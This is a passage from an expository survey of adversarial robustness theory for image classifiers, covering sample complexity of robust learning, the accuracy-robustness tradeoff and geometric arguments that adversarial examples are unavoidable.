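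It follows that at least one minimizer in 16 gets 120 or more witnesses wrong. If fewer did, then even if those got all 600 wrong, the average would be below

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 600+\tfrac{15}{16}\times 120=150.$$

But a minimizer that trained on an example cannot be wrong at the matching witness, because the witness belongs to that example's perturbation set and the minimizer makes no robust errors on its own subset. A minimizer that gets a particular 120 witnesses wrong must therefore have trained on a subset that omits all 120 matching examples. Only a fraction $2^{-120}$ of the subsets, about $7.5\times10^{-37}$, omit all of them.

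Different minimizers could be wrong on different witnesses, so the number of possible error patterns also matters. The witnesses are 600 fixed inputs, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $q \ge d$ fixed inputs in at most $(eq/d)^d$ ways, which is about $1.3\times10^{22}$ here. Multiplying this count by the bound for a single pattern shows that minimizers with 120 or more wrong answers come from at most one subset in 100 trillion. The assumption that 600 tests fail requires at least one in 16, so it is false.

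For $q$ failures in general, the same counts require

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d},$$

which is false whenever $q$ is $60d$ or more. The constant 60 is generous. With $d=10$, the inequality already fails at about 350.

The adversary normally chooses its change after it knows the classifier, which is how a class of VC dimension 1 can produce every pattern of robust errors. In the proof, each example has a single witness, which must work against the whole vote. Once the witnesses are fixed, an error at a witness is an ordinary error, so the ordinary VC dimension limits the possible patterns of error.

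A new example is statistically interchangeable with one left out of training, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on $m-1$ examples is at most $60d/m$. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine votes trained on the first $t$ examples, for many values of $t$. The agnostic case takes more work because the minimizers make robust errors on their own subsets. In that case, the learner uses held-out examples to choose the share of votes required for a positive prediction.

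### The Gaussian model again

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound for Gaussian clouds is consistent with the 2026 theorems because the two results start from different requirements for ordinary learning. The table compares them for linear rules on inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$). The first row gives $d/\varepsilon$ without constant factors, and the second uses the earlier settings for the Gaussian clouds.

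| Distribution | Examples for 1.5% standard error | Examples for 1.5% robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | order of 200,000 | order of 200,000 |
| Gaussian clouds, averaging rule | 1 | about 14 |

The Gaussian clouds are an easy distribution for ordinary learning, so the learner needs far fewer examples than in the worst case. An adversary increases the number needed for the clouds by making the problem harder. The theorem for all distributions already allows for the worst case, so an adversary does not increase the number it requires.

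An adversary can also remove the whole advantage over the worst case. On the barely separated data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, no learner can guarantee a robust error below order $n/m$, the worst-case rate for linear rules.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, applied the counting argument for finite classes to robust error. If the learner knows that the data come from one of $N$ possible distributions, each with a classifier that makes no robust errors, about $\ln N/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to find one with robust error at most $\varepsilon$. They noted that the hard case of Schmidt and colleagues is essentially a choice among $2^n$ distributions, so on the order of $n$ examples are enough. They took this as evidence that a shortage of data is not the main reason classifiers are vulnerable.

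The Gaussian result is still more relevant when the data are easy to learn if robustness isn't required. This seems true of photographs, since networks classify new ones well after training on far fewer examples than worst-case theory requires.

### How much computation?

Nobody can train a classifier on each of $2^{60{,}000}$ subsets, but a random selection of subsets works nearly as well. Montasser proved that on the order of $d^*$ runs of the robust minimizer are enough for any fixed confidence, and they can all run in parallel. The 2019 boosting method needed about $m^d$ runs. For linear rules, $d^*$ is about equal to $d$, and for networks of on-off units it is at most a polynomial in $d$.

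For some classes, however, $d^*$ is $2^{d+1}-1$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Montasser proved that if a learner knows such a class only through a robust minimizer and runs it fewer than $d^*$ times, there is a case in which the learner's robust error exceeds 20 percent with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. With a VC dimension of 20, $d^*$ is more than two million. In ordinary learning, three runs of the ordinary minimizer are enough to match the best possible rate.

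The proof uses pairs of inputs with opposite correct labels. If the minimizer has returned fewer than $d^*$ classifiers, there is a pair for which each of them gives both inputs the same label. Classifiers that the minimizer has not returned give the two inputs different labels, and the correct classifier is almost certainly among these. No matter how the learner combines the classifiers it has, it can only guess which input has which label.

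These results cover only the number of times the minimizer runs, but the time each run takes may be the larger problem. In the final version of *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They built tasks for which the third reason is correct.

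One of these tasks is intractable for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss. Most standard methods work this way, including support vector machines and the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues started with Gaussian noise in $n$ dimensions and chose a hidden subspace at random. Inside the subspace, the two classes are far apart, but many averages over each class match those of the noise. An algorithm that uses only averages therefore learns almost nothing about where the subspace is. It needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, even if every answer is exponentially precise and the adversary can make only small changes.

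Yet polynomially many examples in $n$ contain enough information to identify a classifier that resists much larger changes. An efficient algorithm can also find a linear rule that classifies unaltered inputs well, but not robustly.

The other task is based on cryptography, and the result applies to every efficient learning algorithm. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. The classifier has to separate the generator's strings from random strings. Because the keys are short, the generator produces only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, and nearly every random string is far from all of them. A very robust classifier therefore exists. If the generator has a secret trapdoor, someone who knows it can run this classifier quickly. An efficient algorithm that learned the classifier from examples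 would break the generator. The result assumes that the generator is secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

These tasks prove that robust learning can be intractable when ordinary learning is easy. They are weak evidence about photographs, because Bubeck and colleagues designed them to make the robust signal hard to find, and nobody has shown that it is similarly hard to find in natural images. Adversarial training, which relies on average gradients, has reached robust accuracies above 70 percent on CIFAR-10, so robust learning is at least partly achievable for images.

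### What changes for deep networks?

The 2026 bounds are of no practical use for networks large enough to classify photographs. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues implies that a two-layer network with about 103,000 weights can produce any labelling of 50,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes $60d/m$ at least 60, so the bound is vacuous. Lowering it to 1 percent would take at least 300 million images. Robust learning requires no more data than ordinary learning in these bounds partly because the bounds for ordinary learning are already so high.

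The $60d$ bound also assumes that some network in the class makes no robust errors. Nobody has found such a network for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 grey levels. The agnostic theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it only guarantees a result close to that of the best network in the class. If every network of a given design is fragile, the vote can be fragile too.

Bounds based on weight size have not filled the gap. Yin and colleagues proved that for networks whose layers can stretch an input only by a limited amount, the robust Rademacher complexity contains a term that grows as $\sqrt{n/m}$. Without an adversary, a comparable class has an upper bound that depends only logarithmically on the dimension. Calculating the worst loss in a perturbation set is hard even for a network with one hidden layer, so several groups bounded a substitute loss that is easier to compute. *Adversarial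 Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) calls the bounds then available vacuous in many settings. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that bounding the complexity of a substitute loss does not limit the robust generalization gap, which was then about 20 percentage points for good networks.

Adversarial training outputs a single network of the chosen design, which makes it a proper learner. Montasser and colleagues suggested that this might partly explain the robust generalization gap, but they left open whether any realistic class of networks has weak spots like those in their construction. The later success of single networks trained on generated images suggests that much of the gap had other causes. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether votes of adversarially trained networks generalize better. Their theorem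 does not cover such votes, because it assumes an exact robust minimizer, and adversarial training relies on an attack that can miss the worst perturbation.

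## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

The theorems on robust learning guarantee a robust error close to the lowest in a class, but the classifier that achieves it may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than others in the class, and adversarially trained networks usually do. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 against adversaries of increasing strength and measured its accuracy on the test set.

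| Largest change, in grey levels | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 1 percent against changes of 2 grey levels and close to zero against larger changes. For changes of 8 levels, training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images raised ordinary accuracy to 84.7 percent but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6 percent.

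This loss of accuracy could have three causes. The distribution of images and labels may force even the best possible classifier to give up accuracy for robustness, in which case neither more data nor better training will help. An accurate and robust classifier may exist, but the training set may be too small to identify it. Or the training set may be large enough, but the training method may fail to find that classifier.

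### A reliable feature that is sometimes wrong

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some distributions do force the loss. Their model is the earlier one with 10,000 weak coordinates, each equal to $0.05\,y$ plus noise, and a strong coordinate $x_0$, except that $x_0$ now equals the label $y$ only with probability $p$, and $-y$ otherwise. If the adversary can move every coordinate by 0.1, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-t$ has a robust accuracy of at most

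$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,t .$$

For $p=0.95$ and $t=0.01$ the limit is 19 percent. To see why, take 1,000 ordinary inputs. In about 50 of them $x_0$ is wrong and conflicts with the sum of the weak coordinates, which is almost always right. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy makes about 10 mistakes in all, so it gets at most 10 of these 50 wrong, or 20 percent.

The adversary now shifts the weak coordinates by 0.1, which makes them look like those of the other class, as before. In 950 of the 1,000 inputs, $x_0$ is right and the weak coordinates point the wrong way. These inputs look just like the natural conflicts, but the correct answer is the opposite one, so the classifier can be right on at most 20 percent of them, or 190. In the remaining 50 inputs, $x_0$ and the weak coordinates both point to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right only by making mistakes on ordinary inputs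 where the two agree, and it would lose more of the 190 than it gained.

| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The rule that uses only $x_0$ achieves the values in the top row. The limit applies to every classifier, even one designed with exact knowledge of the distribution, so it persists with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that on this distribution, training a support vector machine in the ordinary way gives over 99 percent standard accuracy and under 1 percent robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95 percent for both.

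The conclusion depends on how much the adversary can change the input. If the adversary can move each coordinate by only 0.025, the summing rule keeps half its signal, or 2.5 standard deviations. Its robust accuracy is then 99.4 percent, and it is still nearly perfect on ordinary inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the tradeoff as occurring for some distributions. The example does not show whether photographs have such a distribution.

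### Standard error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$R(h)=L_D(h)+B(h),$$

$$B(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)=y \text{ and } h(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in P(x)\,].$$

The second part, $B(h)$, is the boundary error: the probability that the classifier is right about an input but the input lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push it across. The equation holds for every classifier because each robust error is either an input the classifier already got wrong or one it gets wrong only under attack.

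They illustrate a conflict between the two parts with inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The line consists of strips as wide as the adversary's radius, with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips has no standard error, but the adversary can always push an input into a neighbouring strip, so its boundary error is 100 percent. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50 percent and no boundary error, so it is more robust.

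Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\max_{x'\in P(x_i)}\ell\big(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the network's output on an altered image with its output on the original, whereas adversarial training compares the output on the altered image with the correct label. The second term uses no labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. For two-label problems, Zhang and colleagues proved that an objective of this form gives an upper bound on robust error, and that no tighter bound of the same kind holds for all distributions.

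The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 grey levels.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, the same increase in $\beta$ lowered accuracy only from 99.4 to 99.2 percent. TRADES also worked against attacks its designers had not chosen, and won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries.

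Neither the equation nor the table shows that a tradeoff is necessary. Both parts of robust error can be zero at once, as they are for the rule that uses $x_0$ when $p=1$. The table gives results for one method with one network design and 50,000 training images, and a better method might improve both columns.

### Learning from wrong labels

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues would be relevant to photographs if they contained patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by an adversary with a small change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such patterns non-robust features. It defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging change the adversary is allowed to make.

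To find out whether useful non-robust features exist, they trained an ordinary network. They then chose a wrong label for each training image, altered the image slightly until the network gave that label, and stored the altered image with the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 the changes had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5, or about 2 grey levels per pixel value (root mean square). To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with every label wrong. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, sorts some ImageNet photographs into a few broad groups, such as dogs and insects.

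| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. In the version in the last row, all the cats might be labeled "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would call the cats in the test set deer. To classify them correctly, it had to learn from the small changes that had caused other animals to be classified as cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these changes contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them.

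They also ran the reverse experiment, starting from an unrelated photograph and adjusting its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded as it did to a given training image. This kept the features that the robust network used and removed most others. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images was fairly accurate and fairly robust. When they built the images from an ordinary network's responses instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ordinary networks are therefore fragile at least partly because of the data they learn from.

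This may also explain transfer, since networks trained on separate samples would pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Objections to the experiment

The journal *Distill* published several responses. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether the alterations had also changed robust features slightly in favour of the new label. They had when the new labels were chosen at random, and a network could gain a little test accuracy from those changes alone. The objection is weaker for the version in which the old label determines the new one, because the robust features then mostly point to the wrong answer.

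In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too classified ordinary test images better than one would expect. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. This changes the account of how information reaches the second network, since the first network's errors can carry some of what it learned. The second network's accuracy on genuine photographs still requires that this information be about photographs and not only about the first network.

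The most direct challenge was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He built adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others still classified them correctly. Only 0.8 percent of them made a newly trained network predict the intended wrong label, compared with 52.1 percent for a standard attack. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds of example, using changes of up to 8 grey levels.

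| Attack used to alter the training images | Correct label on test images | Label that the visible content would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about the correct labels from the examples that do not transfer. Even with the standard attack, the network followed the visible content more often than the alterations, but the reverse was true when the alterations were limited by $\ell_2$ length.

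Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He trained one on 10,000 images that were nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. With pixel values of $-1$ for black and $+1$ for white, a linear rule can separate the two classes even if an adversary moves every pixel by 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9 percent of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image.

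Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their experiments support well the more modest conclusion that some do, and that these are the ones that transfer. Later work casts doubt on the further suggestion that people can't understand such features. Menn and colleagues found that averaged perturbations often showed the outline of an object. The part inside the outline alone reduced accuracy from 82 percent to between 32 and 37 percent, while the part outside reduced it only to between 61 and 69 percent.

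Robust features alone might be enough for an accurate classifier, so useful fragile features don't make a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness necessary. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. Their experiment shows that ordinary networks use fragile features, but a tradeoff would exist only if the best accuracy required them.

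### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that no tradeoff is necessary for standard image datasets. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Adversary's usual radius | Smallest distance between classes |
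|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet they left out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An adversary who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its classification stays the same. For CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.212 between classes would allow changes of about 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual limit of 8.

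Robustness need not reduce accuracy even with less separation. Being robust on an image $x$ requires a mistake on another natural image $z$ only if $z$ has a different label and lies inside the perturbation set of $x$. If the classes are more than $r$ apart, no such $z$ exists. One could then take the classifier with the lowest robust error and correct all its mistakes on natural images without making it less robust.

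But the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. This is a serious limitation, because samples in high dimensions are almost always far apart. In 50,000 examples drawn from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the noise alone would keep the closest pair with different labels about 4.4 apart, or 44 times the adversary's radius of 0.1. The data would look well separated, yet the tradeoff provably exists. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the Gaussian clouds in that model overlap, but nobody could discover the overlap by measuring distances in a sample of this size.

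The classifier in their proof also requires knowing every possible image of each class. A classifier that labels each image by its nearest training image is equivalent to it only with infinite data.

Human vision is better evidence on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers choose changes too small for people to notice, so people are both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that networks outperform people on some image tests, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore suggests that robustness doesn't require a large loss of accuracy, but the last few points of a network's score might still depend on fragile features.

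The changes commonly made to images in robustness tests can also alter what people see in them. In the trial by Bartoldson and colleagues, people classified only about 90 percent of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. If an altered picture of a cat looks like a frog, a classifier that judges it as a person would will be counted as not robust on that picture. A classifier must lose accuracy to be robust here only if nearly the same picture also occurs as an ordinary photograph of a frog.

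### How a correct example can raise the error

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that a tradeoff can arise from limited data even when a perfect robust rule exists and the learner could have chosen it. They used linear regression, in which the learner predicts a number $w\cdot x$ instead of a label. Suppose the true weights are $(1,0,1)$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with the value 1. The third weight must then be 1, but the other two can take any value. The learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the example, which is $(0,0,1)$.

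Now add a second example, $(1,1,0)$, with its correct value of 1. The first two weights have to add up to 1, and the shortest solution makes each of them one half. The first weight has moved towards the truth and the second away from it. If new inputs have an average squared size of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second, the expected squared error before the addition was

$$1\times(0-1)^2+10\times 0^2=1,$$

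and afterwards it is

$$1\times(0.5-1)^2+10\times 0.5^2=2.75.$$

A correct example has almost tripled the error. One more, such as $(1,-1,0)$ with the value 1, would determine both weights and bring the error to zero.

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples close to the training images, and a learner with too little data may fit them in a way that makes it less accurate on other inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this with data that follow a staircase. Given only a few points, an ordinary learner fits a nearly correct straight line, while a robust learner also fits the flat steps around those points and makes large errors where it has no data.

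If the explanation is right, more training data should reduce the loss of accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss did shrink as they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training compared best with ordinary training when there were few training images. Both findings could be right, since Chen, Min and colleagues proved for simple models that the difference in accuracy can grow before it shrinks as data is added.

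Unlabelled images should help too. For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that self-training with unlimited unlabelled data removes the tradeoff. The resulting rule has a standard error no higher than the ordinary rule's, and its robust error equals its standard error. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 grey levels, self-training removed part of the loss in accuracy.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
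|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

With extra images, the accuracy gap between standard and robust networks trained on the same data fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points, while robust accuracy rose by nearly 13 points. Robust training against rotations and small shifts of the image didn't reduce accuracy, even without extra images.

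### Losses that come from training

Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attack on nearly all of its 50,000 training images but on fewer than half of the test images. The network could therefore be both accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but it often failed to be both on new ones.

This result is some evidence against another explanation by Nakkiran, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts. He proposed that robust classifiers must be more complex than ordinary ones, so accuracy suffers when the class of classifiers is too simple. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that networks large enough to fit random labels are hardly too simple. Neither this result nor their reply settles the question, because fitting a finite set of images requires less complexity than classifying all possible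 images.

Better training reduced the loss of accuracy without new data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7 percent, so the loss fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was smaller, and a loss of more than 7 points remained.

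*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) is a theoretical analysis of how training selects features in a small convolutional network. Its artificial data contain robust features, which appear in few places, and fragile features, which appear in many. Ordinary gradient descent learns mainly the fragile features even though the robust ones are available, while adversarial training shifts learning towards the robust ones.

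### The evidence up to 2026

Robust networks are still generally less accurate than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust networks published up to 2024 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 points for networks meant to resist changes of up to 8 grey levels, and 3.5 points for those meant to resist changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 grey levels, it was 8.5 points. It was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories and only 500 training images for each. Of the 184 robust networks Bunzel matched, two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle.

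These figures describe the networks trained so far, which have improved over time in both ordinary and robust accuracy. A leading robust network of 2018 classified 87.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a robust accuracy of about 47 percent. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reached 93.6 percent and 75.3 percent, respectively. Later networks could not have improved on both measures if the distribution of images had forced the loss seen in 2018.

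For images, the evidence favours limited data and imperfect training as the main causes of the accuracy loss in robust classifiers. Adding real unlabelled photographs reduced the loss, as expected if limited data is a cause. Dropout reduced it with the data unchanged, which suggests that imperfect training also contributes. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a better training method can make up for missing data.

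Nobody has shown whether the best possible image classifier must give up accuracy to be robust. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison scored 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10, so at a robust accuracy of 75 percent the unavoidable loss of accuracy is at most about 6 points. This loss could be larger at a robust accuracy of 90 percent, which no network has reached on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8 grey levels.

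## Are adversarial examples unavoidable, or a product of network training?

Networks may have fallen short of 90 percent robust accuracy because no classifier can reach it. Since 2018 theorists have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the geometry of high-dimensional space, the random initial weights, the number of weights, and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. A geometric limit would apply to every classifier, including a person looking at the picture. Random initial weights, small networks and gradient descent are choices engineers make, so a different design or training method might avoid the problems they cause.

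### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the input is on, and it could do this perfectly by measuring the distance from the centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million examples, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack found mistakes by moving inputs only along their own sphere, which never changes the correct label. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

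To see how rare errors can be close to almost everything, suppose the misclassified points form a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 percent of the surface reaches down only to latitude 78.5 degrees, which is far from most places. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. For $n=500$ that is 0.045, and 95 percent of the surface lies within about 5 degrees of the equator. A cap that contains a fraction $\mu$ of the surface therefore has to start at a height of only

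$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. For $\mu$ = 1 percent this number is 2.33, so the cap starts at $2.33/22.4 = 0.104$, or 6 degrees north. Half of all points are within about 0.1 of it, and 98 percent are within 0.2.

The best case for the classifier is that its errors form a cap, because a cap has a greater average distance from the other points than any other set of the same size on the sphere. In high dimensions, every set that is not extremely small lies close to nearly the whole space, which mathematicians call concentration of measure.

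| Error rate | Distance within which half of all points have an error, at best, $n=500$ | The same, $n=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 | 0.086 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 |

Doubling the distance in the first row, for $n=500$, would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the measured distances were all close to the largest possible for the networks' error rates. On this task, only a large reduction in the error rate would have moved the errors much farther away.

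Even on the spheres, the theorem allows a classifier to have no adversarial examples if it makes no errors at all. A network whose units square their inputs learned such a perfect rule from 50 million examples. When trained on only one million, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range a perfect rule requires, and it had adversarial examples.

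### Classes that fill the space of images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits that hold even for a classifier with no errors on ordinary inputs. They assume instead that each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. An image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1, and suppose the classifier gives that class's label to at most half the cube. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within $\ell_2$ distance $r$ of a different answer, with probability at least

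$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

If a class fills half the cube evenly, $U$ is 2, and a change of length 1 is enough for at least 99.9 percent of its members. On a CIFAR-10-sized image, a change of that length has a root mean square of less than 5 grey levels per value.

Photographs fill far less of the cube than that. If each of the 3,072 values in a class of images could vary over only half its range, the class would occupy a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the cube and $U$ would be $2^{3072}$. The formula would then guarantee nothing until $r$ reached about 18, which is equivalent to changing every value by a third of the full brightness range. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, the result is weak even for classes that fill the cube. It guarantees only that a region covering half the cube grows to at least 53 percent of it when the adversary may change each value by up to 8 grey levels, and Shafahi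 and colleagues note that some regions grow almost that slowly.

Shafahi and colleagues also examined whether having many pixels in itself makes images easier to attack. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of 2 × 2 identical pixels quadruples the dimension. They proved that this exactly doubles the $\ell_2$ change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The image's $\ell_2$ norm also doubles, so the digits are as hard to attack as before in proportion to their size. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values as these enlarged digits (3,072 against 3,136), yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They consider the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the measure of distance.

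*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes, more realistically, that images come from a generator, a function that turns $k$ random normal numbers into a picture. If moving the $k$ numbers by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, then for any classifier that gives no single label to more than half the images, at least 83 percent of images are within $2L$ of one with a different label. When $L$ is 1 and a typical image has length $\sqrt k$, that distance is 20 percent of the image's length for $k=100$ but only 2 percent for $k=10{,}000$. The limit applies even to a perfect classifier, because a small change may turn a picture of one thing into a genuine picture of another.

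The result could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of images, and no single label covers nearly half of the images under either classifier. Then for at least a fraction $0.83 - 2\delta$ of images, some change of length $2L$ fools both.

Fawzi and colleagues fitted generators with $k=100$ to two datasets and compared the limit with real networks. The table shows what length of change, as a share of the image's length, is enough to alter the classification of a quarter of the images.

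| Images | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36% | 1.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The limit for CIFAR-10 is 50 times what the adversarially trained network achieved, so a smooth generator does not rule out much more robust classifiers. In principle, part of this improvement is easy to get by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. An attacker would then gain little from changes that lead away from realistic images. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the original classifier withstands changes of a given size between generated images, the modified one withstands arbitrary changes at least half that size. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this would raise robustness to arbitrary changes from 0.02 to about 0.3 percent, provided that the images really came from the generator.

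### Are photographs spread out in this way?

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the geometric explanation measurable in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For a given distribution of inputs, they asked how little a set of a given probability can grow when expanded to include every input within distance $r$. If a classifier is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, and every set with that probability grows to at least 60 percent, the classifier's robust error is at least 60 percent. They tested this on images by searching for sets that grow slowly. On CIFAR-10, one set grew from a probability of about 6 percent to 18 percent when expanded to include changes of up to 8 grey levels.

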